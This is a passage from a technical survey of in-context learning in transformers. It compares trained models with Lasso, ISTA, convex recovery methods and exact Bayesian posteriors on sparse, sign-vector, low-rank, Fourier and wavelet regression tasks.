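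Depth proportional to 1/ε can be large. In the 20-dimensional sparse task with ten examples, β is about 5 and B² is about 12, so ε = 0.1 would take about 600 layers. For comparison, always predicting zero gives a loss of about 1.5. The layer count is a worst-case upper bound, and ISTA often converges faster, but the theorem does not explain how a 12-layer network could reach this accuracy.

For noisy outputs Bai and colleagues have a sharper result. Let the inputs be standard normal, let w have at most s non-zero entries, and let the noise variance be σ². With at least on the order of s log d examples, a transformer that approximates Lasso has, with high probability, a squared prediction error of at most

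σ² (1 + O(s log d / k))

Noise contributes σ² to the risk, so the excess risk is of order σ² s log d / k. No method that has to work for every sparse w can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This is a weaker standard than Bayes-optimality, which concerns the average risk under one prior. Once the examples have identified the support, the posterior mean's excess risk falls to about σ² s / k. The number of layers in this theorem grows as 1/σ², so the theorem does not cover the noiseless task on which Garg and colleagues trained their model.

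The worked example progresses slowly and ends with an error because it uses the same threshold in every iteration. Suppose instead that the threshold starts at 1/3 and falls by a third after each iteration. It then removes the two wrong weights every time, and the error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.667, then to 0.444. After 12 iterations the error is 0.008, compared with 0.151 for the fixed threshold. This schedule suits a true weight of 1 but would work less well for a weight of 3, so a good schedule depends on the distribution of tasks. Learning the schedule from sample tasks is the idea behind learned ISTA (LISTA), which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010.

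LISTA and its usual variants learn matrices that fit one particular X. In-context learning needs something more general, because every prompt has new inputs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, therefore propose LISTA-VM, for "varying measurements". Its update is

w ← S( w − M Xᵀ(Xw − y) / (2k + 1) )

Each layer has its own learned threshold and matrix M, which are the same for all prompts, while X comes from the prompt through attention. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with L such layers and four heads per layer can bring the distance between its estimate and the true weights below b·exp(−αL). Here b is an upper bound on the sum of the true weights' absolute values, and α depends on the number of examples. Halving the error bound therefore takes a fixed number of extra layers.

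The proof assumes noiseless outputs and at least 8(4s − 2)²(log d + log s + log(1/δ))/c examples, where δ is the allowed failure probability and c is an unspecified constant. For s = 3, d = 20 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is about 5,100/c examples. The theorem could cover ten examples only if c were above 500, so evidence for problems of this size has to come from experiments.

### Twelve layers against twelve iterations

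Liu and colleagues ran such experiments with 20 weights, three of them non-zero, and ten noiseless examples. They trained two 12-layer models, a GPT-2-style model with a width of 256 and a small transformer with a width of 42 and the same four ReLU heads per layer as in their construction. They ran each competing algorithm for 12 iterations.

On prompts with new inputs, the GPT-2 model had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer, LISTA-VM, and then ISTA and an accelerated version of it. LISTA-VM's error was about 0.68. The older LISTA and a variant, LISTA-CP, stayed at about 3 even when Liu and colleagues trained them on varying inputs. If these figures are mean squared errors, as the training loss suggests, then always predicting zero would also give an error of 3, so neither algorithm had learned anything useful.

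Dividing by 3 to match the previous section's scale gives LISTA-VM an error of 0.23, and ISTA's must be higher. On Garg and colleagues' prompts, Lasso had an error of 0.08 at ten examples. ISTA's error was evidently still well above that after 12 iterations, so a transformer that beats ISTA may not beat Lasso.

In a second, more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues confined the three non-zero weights to the first ten coordinates, in both training and testing. Both transformers improved a great deal, while the general-purpose algorithms hardly changed. When Liu and colleagues built the restriction into LISTA-VM by hand, its error fell to about 0.07, similar to the small transformer's. The experiment shows that the transformers had learned a feature of their task prior that Lasso on all 20 coordinates cannot use. However, this version of the task doesn't require sparsity, because ten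 noiseless examples determine ten weights exactly, and ordinary least squares on the right ten coordinates would have had no error.

### Lasso on fixed features

A transformer can use the same approach for nonlinear functions. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, start from Barron's classical result that a function without too much high-frequency content is close to a weighted sum of simple steps, each rising from 0 to 1 along some direction in the input space. They show that one fixed set of n steps can approximate every function in a broad class, with a bound on the sum of the absolute weights. Lasso penalises this sum. Their transformer evaluates the n steps at each input, then finds the weights with a thresholding algorithm like ISTA.

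The weights need not be sparse, since a modest sum of absolute values allows many small non-zero entries. Leaving out constants and most logarithms, and taking both the noise and the complexity of the class to be about 1, the bound on the squared error is

1/√k + n/L + (log A)/n

where A is the number of points needed to cover the function class and its inputs to a given precision. More examples reduce the first term and more features the last, but every added feature calls for more layers. To bring each term down to 0.01 would take 10,000 examples, 100 log A features and 10,000 log A layers. So Li and colleagues establish what transformers can do in principle, at a size far from that of the trained models. Their bound also holds for each function in the class separately and involves no task prior, so it says little about Bayes-optimality.

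### What training finds

These results all prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. A network with quite different weights might also make the same predictions as Lasso, so matching predictions would not show that training had found these weights.

Transformers that carry out Lasso have been proven to exist, but the proofs use ReLU or logistic attention, while GPT-2-style models use softmax. Bai and colleagues regard their choice of attention as a technical convenience. That seems reasonable, but the layer counts are not necessarily exact for a softmax model.

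There is much less evidence that training finds these weights. Bai and colleagues prove that if a transformer of the right size minimises the average loss on enough training prompts, its excess risk on new sparse problems is also of order σ² s log d / k, plus a term that shrinks with the number of prompts. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. It also does not imply that the minimiser runs Lasso. If some weights within the permitted size gave predictions closer to the posterior mean than Lasso's, their expected loss would be lower, and with enough prompts the minimiser would have to do about as well.

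Liu and colleagues' small transformer could in principle have learned LISTA-VM, since it has the same form as their construction. Its error was lower than that of LISTA-VM trained directly, so it probably learned something else, although the two were also trained with different losses. We can't determine which algorithm it learned from prediction errors alone. In the construction, every layer holds a complete estimate of w, each estimate follows from the previous one by the update formula, and small entries become exactly zero. One could test whether a trained model shares these properties by trying to read w out of its layers.

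It is easier to check whether a trained model's predictions match Lasso's, and the answer depends on the task. When the support can be anywhere, the error curves from Garg and colleagues and the implied weights from Panwar and colleagues are both close to Lasso's. When Liu and colleagues restricted the support, the transformers improved but the Lasso algorithms did not. A model that had only learned Lasso on all 20 coordinates would not have benefited from the restriction.

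Even close agreement in predictions doesn't show which method a transformer uses. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer for linear regression with a noise level that varies from prompt to prompt. It fits ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples and keeps the one with the lowest error on the rest, whereas the exact posterior mean is a weighted average of ridge solutions. With m possible noise levels, the mean squared distance between the two predictors is still at most of order (log m / k)^(1/3), so with enough examples their predictions would be hard to tell apart.

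### A comparison across sparsity levels

Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, compare Lasso with a transformer that outputs the weights themselves. This amortized estimator does its heavy computation once, during training, and then handles each new dataset in a single pass. For each weight, the network outputs a size and a multiplier between 0 and 1 that can set the weight to zero. There are 100 weights, and the share that are zero ranges from 5 to 100 per cent in steps of five. Each task has 400 to 500 examples with noise of variance 1, and the network trains on 5,400 tasks.

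Shreshtth and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Lasso's similarity was close to 1 at every sparsity level. After 100 passes through the training tasks, the transformer's similarity was above 0.85 for vectors with up to 60 per cent zeros and lower for sparser ones. After 500 passes, it was close to Lasso's at every sparsity level.

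This is weak evidence that the network had learned to exploit sparsity. With several times more examples than weights, ordinary least squares would also do well, even though it ignores sparsity. With five non-zero weights of variance 1 and 450 examples, its cosine similarity would be about 0.97, and higher for denser vectors. (Shreshtth and colleagues give the variance as 3 in one place and 1 in another; 3 would raise this figure.) Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the estimate, so it can't detect uniform shrinkage.

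Their stability figures, however, suggest that the transformer did not reliably find the zeros. They measured how much the estimated weights vary between datasets with the same true weights. With 500 examples and 95 per cent zeros, the average standard deviation was 0.085, while least squares would have about 0.05. An estimator that had reliably found the zeros would vary much less than either. The experiment compares the transformer with Lasso but has no posterior baseline, so it doesn't show how far the transformer is from the Bayes-optimal estimator.

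### A transformer as the yardstick

In 2023, Panwar and colleagues tested transformers on sparse combinations of nonlinear features. The inputs have ten coordinates, and the features are the 55 degree-2 monomials, meaning products of two coordinates, including squares. Each function is a weighted sum of ten monomials. Lasso on all 55 was one of the baselines. They trained models on a limited number of sets of ten monomials and tested them on sets unseen in training. With enough variety in training, the models generalised to new sets. A strict Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training sets could not do this, because it would give every other set a probability of zero.

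The natural benchmark for new sets of features is the posterior under the full distribution, in which any ten features can be active. There are about 29 billion possible sets, too many to enumerate for every prompt, so Panwar and colleagues used a transformer trained on the full distribution instead.

Such a stand-in's error is an upper bound on the Bayes error, so if a model trained on fewer sets has an error 0.1 higher on the same prompts, its error is at least 0.1 above the Bayes error. Agreement between the two models doesn't show that either is Bayes-optimal, because they may share a limitation, as two copies of Garg and colleagues' sparse model might after five examples.

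When the outputs have no noise, part of the true Bayes curve for this task is known without a stand-in. By the same argument as for sparse linear weights, 11 examples are enough to rule out every wrong set of ten features, so the Bayes error is zero from 11 examples on. Any error that Lasso or the stand-in still has there is Bayes gap. A smaller version of the task would allow a fuller check. With five input coordinates there are 15 products, and with three active there are only 455 possible sets, so one could compute the exact posterior mean for every prompt, with or without noise. If a transformer trained on the full distribution closely matched that mean, using one as the benchmark for 55 features would be easier to defend.

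## Sign vectors and low-rank matrices

Sparsity is one of several kinds of structure that make it possible to recover a weight vector from fewer examples than it has entries. In 2023, Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions with three other kinds of structure, again with noiseless outputs. They compared the models with convex optimisation methods where a suitable one existed.

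### The tasks and their convex methods

In the sign-vector task, each of the 20 weights is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the low-rank task, the 100 weights form a 10 by 10 matrix of rank one, W = abᵀ, where a and b each contain ten standard normal numbers. In the remaining task, which is artificial, the 20 weights are zz, a vector z of ten numbers from {−2, −1, 1, 2} followed by a copy of itself.

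The convex methods come from a general recipe in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010). It forms the convex hull of a set of simple vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. It then finds the smallest scaled copy of the hull that contains a weight vector fitting the examples, and picks that vector. For sign vectors the hull is a cube, so the method minimises the largest absolute entry. For rank-one matrices it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For vectors with a single non-zero entry it minimises the sum of absolute weights, the same quantity that Lasso penalises.

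| Task | Convex method | Its recovery bound | Examples the exact posterior needs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign vectors, d = 20 | Minimum largest entry | d/2 = 10 | 1 |
| Rank-one matrices, q = 10, d = 100 | Minimum nuclear norm | 3r(2q − r) = 57 | 20 |
| Repeated vectors, d = 20 | None | None | 1 |

Panwar and colleagues describe these bounds as the minimum number of examples needed for exact recovery. That is misleading, because *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* shows that this many examples are enough for the convex methods to succeed with high probability. Other methods may need far fewer.

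On sign vectors, the transformer's error curve closely followed that of the convex method. Its implied weights were near the least-squares weights at first and later agreed with the convex solution. On rank-one matrices, the transformer had a lower error than nuclear-norm minimisation, though Panwar and colleagues used a larger network for this task, with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 512. They also tested weights drawn from a normal distribution that varies much more in some directions than in others. The posterior mean then has a closed form, and the model's implied weights nearly matched it at every context length.

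### One example identifies a sign vector

With continuous inputs, two different sign vectors almost surely give different outputs on an example, because the outputs match only if a signed sum of the inputs at the positions where the vectors differ is exactly zero. There are 2²⁰ sign vectors, about a million, so almost surely only one of them fits the first example. The Bayes error is therefore 1 with no examples and 0 with one or more.

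Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction*, study this kind of problem in high dimensions. They note that brute-force search can recover sparse weights of 0 and 1 from a single example if the noise is small enough, whereas Lasso fails with so few examples. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for integer weights that can succeed with one example and doesn't assume sparsity.

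Finding the signs is a version of the subset-sum problem from cryptography, where the task is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Here the total is (y + Σxᵢ)/2, the sum of the inputs whose weight is +1. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case. The classical result that Gamarnik and colleagues extend gives an efficient method for typical cases, but only when the numbers have more than about p²/2 bits, where p is the length of the list. For 20 weights that is about 200 bits, and neural networks usually compute with 32 or fewer.

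Brute force needs less precision, but singling out one sign vector from one example still typically requires the output to within about 0.000007, while the outputs have a standard deviation of 4.5. If a predictor can only detect misfits larger than 0.1, then on average about 13,000 wrong vectors still fit one example, about 140 fit two, about one fits three, and almost none fit four.

Minimising the largest entry makes much less use of the data. It succeeds when none of the directions that the examples leave undetermined leads from the true corner into the cube. By a standard count of how many orthants a random subspace meets, the probability of this with k examples equals the chance of getting at most k − 1 heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin. That is 1 per cent at five examples, 50 per cent at ten and 99 per cent at 15, so at the bound of d/2 the method succeeds half the time.

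The transformer also finds the signs late. Panwar and colleagues plot the recovered weights for one function, and the entries begin to look like +1 and −1 only after more than ten examples. Limited numerical precision could explain errors in the first three examples or so. After that, the signs are easy to distinguish in principle, so the remaining delay suggests the network can't carry out the search.

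This also undermines Panwar and colleagues' explanation that the model agrees with least squares early on because the posterior mean is still near zero. That explanation is reasonable for sparse weights, but for noiseless sign vectors the posterior mean after one example is already a vector of ±1 entries. At that point, minimum-norm least squares has a normalised error of 0.95, and the solution that minimises the largest absolute entry has an error of about 0.98. A model whose weights are near either solution is about as far from the posterior mean as one that always answers zero.

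### A small amount of noise

Even a little noise can make the sign vector ambiguous, as an example with three signs shows. Let the input be x = (1.1, 0.6, 0.45) and the output y = 0.05. The eight possible sign vectors give outputs of ±2.15, ±1.25, ±0.95 and ±0.05. Without noise, only (1, −1, −1) matches y. But the opposite vector, (−1, 1, 1), gives −0.05, only 0.1 away.

Now suppose that the outputs have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) derives the posterior-mean predictor for a general task distribution with such noise. When all sign vectors are equally likely beforehand, each has posterior probability

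p(w | X, y) ∝ exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²)

and the posterior mean is the average of the vectors with these weights. In this example only the two opposite vectors matter.

| Noise σ | Probability of (1, −1, −1) | Posterior mean | Normalised expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | (0.76, −0.76, −0.76) | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | (0.24, −0.24, −0.24) | 0.94 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is less than 8 per cent of the standard deviation of the outputs for this input, yet it makes the best possible prediction almost useless. A second example usually shows which of the two vectors is correct. With x = (0.3, 0.8, −0.2), for instance, the two vectors give −0.3 and 0.3, which are six noise standard deviations apart.

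The input in this example was chosen because its two smallest outputs nearly coincide. With 20 weights, the input need not be specially chosen, because a single output always has thousands of near neighbours. Whether the ideal error curve falls at once or over several examples therefore depends heavily on the noise level.

### Rank-one matrices

A rank-one 10 by 10 matrix has 19 free parameters, although the vectors a and b contain 20 numbers, because doubling one vector and halving the other leaves the matrix unchanged. *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (2010) gives (n₁ + n₂ − r)r as the least number of measurements that any method needs for an n₁ by n₂ matrix of rank r, which is 19 here. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011), in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, prove that 2nr − r² + 1 random measurements, or 20 here, are enough to recover a fixed n by n matrix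 by searching for the lowest-rank matrix that fits them. Neither this result nor the definition of Bayes error limits computing time, so the Bayes error is zero from 20 examples on.

The nuclear-norm bound of 57 examples is three times the matrix's 19 free parameters. *New Null Space Results and Recovery Thresholds for Matrix Rank Minimization* (2010) reports that simulations and theory suggest that recovering a typical matrix takes at most about three times as many measurements as free parameters. The bound is therefore closer to the most examples the method would need than to the number at which it starts to work. A transformer that succeeded with 50 examples would not necessarily be better than nuclear-norm minimisation. Panwar and colleagues avoid this problem by running nuclear-norm minimisation on the prompts and comparing its errors with the transformer's.

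The transformer's lower error shows that nuclear-norm minimisation is not the posterior mean for this task, but it does not show how close the transformer comes to that mean. With fewer than 20 examples, many matrices can fit, and a model could beat the convex method by averaging over them. From 20 examples on, only one rank-one matrix fits, so a model could beat the convex method only by finding that matrix sooner, and all of the transformer's remaining error is Bayes gap. The larger network may also have contributed to the result, and a 24-layer model might beat the convex method on sign vectors too.

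### Repeated vectors

The convex recipe relies on the vectors to be recovered being corners of the hull, and Panwar and colleagues designed the repeated vectors to break this condition. Here the hull consists of all vectors vv whose entries lie between −2 and 2, so its corners are the 1,024 such vectors whose entries are all ±2. The task has about a million possible vectors, and many, such as those whose entries are all ±1, lie strictly inside the hull. A smaller copy of the hull contains such a vector, along with other vectors that may fit the same examples.

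The transformer trained on this task did better on it than the sign-vector transformer did on sign vectors. Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers do not require convexity conditions on the weights. That is a fair conclusion, but the task is also easier than its million possible vectors suggest. Each function can be written as

wᵀx = Σ zᵢ(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁₀), with i running from 1 to 10

so it is an ordinary linear function of ten sums. Ten noiseless examples determine z by least squares, without any use of the fact that its entries are whole numbers. With equally likely values, minimum-norm least squares on the ten sums has a normalised error of 1 − k/10, or 0.5 after five examples. On sign vectors, least squares has an error of 0.75 at that point. A model that had learned only that the weights repeat could thus account for the better result.

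The convex recipe also still works in part. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* shows that (p + j)/2 examples suffice, with high probability, for a vector on a j-dimensional face of a cube in p dimensions. On the ten sums, if at least one entry of z is ±2 and j entries are ±1, this gives (10 + j)/2 examples, and ten are always enough. Showing that a transformer uses the whole numbers as well as the repetition would require comparing it with least squares on the ten sums for k below ten. The exact posterior again has zero error from the first example on.

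Another test by Panwar and colleagues supports the simpler account. On prompts with dense normal weights, the model trained on repeated vectors did worse than the sign-vector model. A predictor that uses only the ten sums can't represent differences between the two halves of a weight vector, and in a dense vector those differences account for half the variance. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds related behaviour in a different setting. There, in-context learning reduces noise, and the model performs accurate low-rank regression when the task structure is aligned with the context.

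### The sampled posterior

Panwar and colleagues estimated the posterior mean for smaller versions of two tasks, one with sign vectors of eight weights and one with rank-one 4 by 4 matrices, using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The transformers' errors closely matched those of the sampled posterior mean and were sometimes slightly lower, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to the sampler also being an approximation.

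NUTS moves through a continuous space using the gradient of the log posterior density. It can't jump from −1 to +1, so sign vectors need an adjustment, such as a continuous prior with peaks near the two values. Noiseless outputs are also a problem, because vectors that don't fit exactly have probability zero, which leaves no gradient to guide the sampler towards those that do. The usual remedy is to assume some noise. The passage that reports the comparison gives neither the noise level nor the treatment of the signs, although both affect which posterior the sampler approximates.

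Suppose that there are eight weights and the outputs are noiseless, but the posterior assumes noise σ. If a wrong vector differs from the true one in h signs, the ratio of its posterior probability to that of the true vector is (1 + 4h/σ²)^(−k/2) on average over the inputs. The table shows how the sum of these averages over all 255 wrong vectors depends on the noise level.

| Assumed noise σ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
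|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.19 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 65 | 17 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

The posterior is usually close to certain after two examples if the assumed noise is 0.1, but with an assumed noise of 1 it still gives substantial weight to wrong vectors after four. Its error then declines gradually, as it would for a method that finds the signs step by step. The true posterior for the noiseless task has no error after one example. Wherever the transformer did better than the sampled posterior with at least one example in the context, the sampler's error must have been above zero, so the transformer was not being compared with the exact posterior mean.

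For sign vectors, the agreement shows that the transformer predicts about as well as an approximate Bayesian calculation under unstated assumptions, but not that it is Bayes-optimal for its own task. The exact calculation would have been easy for eight weights, which allow only 256 sign vectors, and manageable even for 20. In a separate experiment, Panwar and colleagues compute an exact predictor over fixed sets of up to 2²⁰ weight vectors, which is the number of sign vectors of length 20. Their description of the exact posterior mean as intractable for this task is therefore too strong.

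The low-rank comparison is better evidence, because a and b are continuous and NUTS can sample them directly. A rank-one 4 by 4 matrix has seven free parameters, and eight examples determine it. With fewer than seven examples, a continuous range of matrices fits, so the posterior mean averages over them, and a model that picked just one would tend to have a higher error. Close agreement in error with so few examples therefore suggests that the transformer does something like averaging. However, the sampler's noise level also matters here, and similar errors don't guarantee similar predictions.

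This case has a more reliable benchmark. Given a, the outputs are linear in b, which has a normal prior, so the average over b has a closed form. The average over a can then be estimated by drawing many values of a from its prior and weighting each by the marginal likelihood of the outputs. This works without assuming any noise for up to four examples.

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) later trained transformers to sample from a posterior in context. On real-world datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from leading Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational methods. This tests the whole distribution rather than only the posterior mean, but the comparison is still with other approximations.

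## Random Fourier series

Most of the functions so far were linear in the input. In 2023, Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on functions that rise and fall many times. Each function takes a single number x between −5 and 5 and has the form

f(x) = a₀ + Σ [aₙ cos(nπx/5) + bₙ sin(nπx/5)], with n running from 1 to 10

This is a Fourier series, the sum of a constant and a set of waves. A wave of frequency n completes n cycles across the interval, and the fastest wave repeats every unit of x. The 21 coefficients are independent and standard normal, the inputs are uniform on the interval, and the outputs have no noise.

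### Linear in 21 features

The function is nonlinear in x but linear in its coefficients. Let Φ(x) be the vector containing the constant 1 and the 20 sine and cosine values at x, and let w be the vector of coefficients. Then f(x) = wᵀΦ(x), which is the linear task of Garg and colleagues with 21 computed features in place of 20 raw inputs. The coefficients are again standard normal, so minimum-norm least squares on the features gives the exact posterior mean.

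Panwar and colleagues used this estimator as their baseline. Unlike the Lasso baseline in the sparse task, it is the true posterior mean. As with dense linear weights, it is also the MAP estimate, so agreement with it can't show whether a network averages over the posterior or finds its mode.

Any 21 different inputs determine all the coefficients, counting −5 and 5 as the same point because every wave has the same value at both. The Bayes error therefore falls roughly linearly with the number of examples and is zero from 21 examples on.

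*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies the general case, in which a fixed feature map turns each input into a list of features and only the linear weights w change between prompts. If the weights have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean is ridge regression on the features, with a penalty of σ²/τ² on the squared length of w when the squared errors are summed. The paper gives the same penalty for a formula that averages the squared errors over k examples, but the penalty must then also be divided by k.

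### One example

The posterior mean after a single example has a short formula. Under the prior, the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ is

K(x − x′) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) = 1 + Σ cos(nπ(x − x′)/5)

because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b). At x = x′ every cosine is 1, so the variance of the function is 11 at every input. After one example (x₁, y₁), the posterior mean at x is

y₁ K(x − x₁) / 11

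and the variance that remains is 11 − K(x − x₁)²/11. The table gives both for an example at x₁ = 0 with output 3.3, about one standard deviation above zero.

| Query x | Covariance K | Prediction | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.26 | 3.08 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 6.85 | 2.06 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 0.7 | −1.78 | −0.53 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.30 |

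The example is informative only within about half a unit on either side. Averaged over all queries, it removes 5 per cent of the variance.

The formula also provides a test of whether a network has learned these particular waves. Suppose the one example is at 4.9 and the query is at −4.9. The two inputs are almost as far apart as possible, but the waves repeat with a period equal to the interval's length, so the distance that matters for the covariance is only 0.2. If the example's output is 3.3, the correct prediction is 2.46. A network that only interpolated between nearby inputs would predict a value close to zero.

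The same calculation gives the amplitude of each frequency in the prediction. After one example, the minimum-norm coefficients are y₁Φ(x₁)/11, so the sine and cosine at each frequency combine into a wave of amplitude |y₁|/11. This is 0.3 for all ten waves in the table's example. The prior gives every coefficient the same variance, so the posterior mean weights all frequencies equally, even though favoring slow waves would give a smoother function through the point.

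With two examples, the amplitudes depend on the data. If the inputs are 0 and 0.1 and both outputs are 1, the amplitudes are still nearly equal, at 0.094 for the slowest wave and 0.089 for the fastest. If the outputs are instead 1 and −1, the function has to fall steeply between the two inputs, and the amplitudes rise from 0.08 for the slowest wave to 0.83 for the fastest. A drop of this size is not unusual under the prior, since function values at inputs 0.1 apart have a root-mean-square difference of 1.2. Averaged over many random prompts, the spectrum at k = 2 is still close to flat.

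### The trained model's errors and frequencies

Panwar and colleagues plotted the transformer's error against k alongside that of least squares on the Fourier features, and the two curves were close. They were closer still for models with 18 and 21 layers. Because least squares is exactly Bayes-optimal here, this match is better evidence of Bayes-optimal prediction than the match with Lasso on sparse weights.

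The advantage of depth may come from extra layers leaving room for more successive corrections to the fit. The largest gap between 21 random inputs averages about 1.7 units, while the fastest wave repeats every unit. Least squares can still recover the function inside such a gap when the arithmetic is exact, but small errors at the examples grow into large ones there. A network that solves the regression by successive corrections would therefore need many of them near 21 examples.

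Panwar and colleagues also took a discrete Fourier transform of the model's predictions across the interval, because an error curve doesn't show what kind of function the model predicts. The transform splits values at evenly spaced points into waves and gives the amplitude of each. It is the counterpart of implied weights for this task, because the posterior mean is a sum of the 21 features and the transform recovers its coefficients exactly from 21 or more points. With more than 21 points, it can also detect frequencies above 10. The prior rules these out, so any sizeable amplitude there would show that the network had learned the features imperfectly.

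When the model was tested on functions with no frequency above 4, the spectrum of its predictions was flat across all ten frequencies at k = 2. By k = 21, the model had recovered the true maximum frequency of 4.

The exact posterior mean behaves in nearly the same way. Its prior allows frequencies up to 10, so only the examples can rule out the higher ones. If the examples act like random directions in the space of coefficients, the share of the predicted function's squared coefficients above frequency 4 is about 2.6 per cent times the number of examples still needed to reach 21. That gives 50 per cent at two examples, compared with about 57 per cent for a flat spectrum, 29 per cent at ten examples and zero at 21. The spectra at the two ends of this range agree with the estimate, but a sharper test would compare the model's coefficients with those of the posterior mean at about ten examples,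 where the examples have ruled out only part of the high-frequency range.

The flat spectrum is compatible with spectral bias, which *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes as the finding that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target function earlier in training. Spectral bias concerns how the weights change during training. In Panwar and colleagues' test, the weights stay fixed and only the number of examples grows, so a network could learn slow waves first during training and still treat all ten frequencies equally in context. A prior that mixes narrow and wide frequency ranges gives a different result, which the next section covers.

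### Learning the features

In the linear task the inputs are already the features, so the network only has to learn a regression method. In the Fourier task it receives only x and must also learn 20 waves, which stay the same throughout training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a transformer can divide this work, with the feed-forward layers computing nonlinear features of each input and attention combining the features and outputs of the examples.

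One feed-forward layer has enough units to compute these waves. In a GPT-2-style model of width 256, such a layer normally has 1,024 units. If these were ReLUs, each could add one bend to a function of x, and straight segments joined at 1,000 evenly spaced bends would follow the fastest wave to within 0.0005. All the waves can share the same bends.

The regression on top of the features can also fit into a transformer. Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer can come within ε of ridge regression on the output of an L-layer feed-forward network, using L layers for the features plus a number of order

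κ log(B_Φ B_w / ε), where κ = 1 + B_Φ²/λ

Here B_Φ bounds the length of the feature vector, B_w bounds the weights, and λ is the ridge penalty. In the Fourier task, B_Φ is √11. Halving the error ε adds only a fixed number of layers, but κ grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover noiseless outputs.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct the features with attention instead. Their ReLU attention layers multiply chosen entries of the prompt to compute the powers x², x³ and so on exactly, and similar layers compute splines, which are functions made of joined polynomial pieces. A final attention layer without softmax then approximates least squares. It averages the products of outputs and features over the examples, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the inverse of the features'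 expected covariance. The depth does not depend on the desired accuracy.

That shortcut works only with long contexts, because the fixed matrix does not depend on where the inputs in a particular prompt lie. With the 21 Fourier features, the shortcut's normalised error would be 20/k, which is 0.95 at 21 examples, where exact least squares has no error, and 0.1 at 200. Even with the best possible shrinkage at each k, the error would be 20/(k + 20), or 0.49 at 21 examples. A transformer whose error stays close to the exact curve must therefore adapt to the inputs in its prompt in a way that this last layer does not.

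These constructions show only what is possible, but Guo and colleagues also examined trained models. Small transformers came close to the optimal error on their tasks. Linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a network's internal values, indicated that the lower layers compute the features and the upper layers perform the regression. They also fed ordinary linear problems to the upper layers alone, through a newly trained input layer, and the resulting predictions were nearly optimal. This is stronger evidence than the probe results, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

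The features in those tasks came from a small network of linear maps and leaky ReLUs (ReLUs that shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero). A transformer's feed-forward layers have a similar structure, so these features are probably among the easier ones for it to learn. Nobody has yet shown the same division of labour for the Fourier task.

### Random waves in ten dimensions

Panwar and colleagues had less success with random Fourier features, which are waves over inputs with several coordinates. Each feature has the form cos(ωᵀx + δ), where the vector ω sets the wave's direction and frequency, and δ shifts it. They drew ω and δ at random once and kept them fixed during training, so only the weights on the features changed between prompts. Least squares on the features again gives the exact posterior mean.

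The transformer did well on one- and four-dimensional inputs. In ten dimensions, its predictions were far from the posterior mean, and its error fell little after about 15 examples. The posterior mean is exact here, so a proxy baseline can't explain the gap.

Predicting well without accurate features is much harder in higher dimensions. Suppose the inputs and the vectors ω are standard normal, and a predictor uses only the smoothness of such functions, averaged over all the waves that might have been drawn. One example then removes on average 45 per cent of the variance in one dimension, 4 per cent in four and 0.03 per cent in ten. With 20 known features, one example removes about 5 per cent even in ten dimensions. A network with poor features can still interpolate between nearby examples in one dimension, but in ten dimensions there are hardly any nearby examples.

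The model's early improvement in ten dimensions therefore suggests that it had learned something about the features, but not enough to match the posterior mean. Representing the features should not have been the main difficulty, because each wave varies along only one direction. A feed-forward layer can project the input onto that direction and then approximate a cosine of a single number, much as it would in one dimension.

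Finding the right directions during training may be harder. In ten dimensions, a wave with the wrong ω is almost uncorrelated with the correct one, so a small adjustment to ω barely changes the loss. One could test this by setting the first layer's weights to the correct directions before training, or by giving the network the features as inputs. If the gap then disappeared, the network would be doing the regression correctly, and the cause would be its difficulty in learning the features. Otherwise, this explanation would be wrong.

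### Haar wavelets

Panwar and colleagues found a smaller shortfall with Haar wavelets, which are step functions. The first is positive on the left half of an interval and negative on the right half, and the others are narrower copies that fit into the halves, quarters and so on. A weighted sum of them is also a step function. The standard model's error was 0.18, compared with 0.07 for both a larger model and the exact predictor. The standard model's mean squared distance from the posterior mean was therefore about 0.11, and the larger model's was close to zero.

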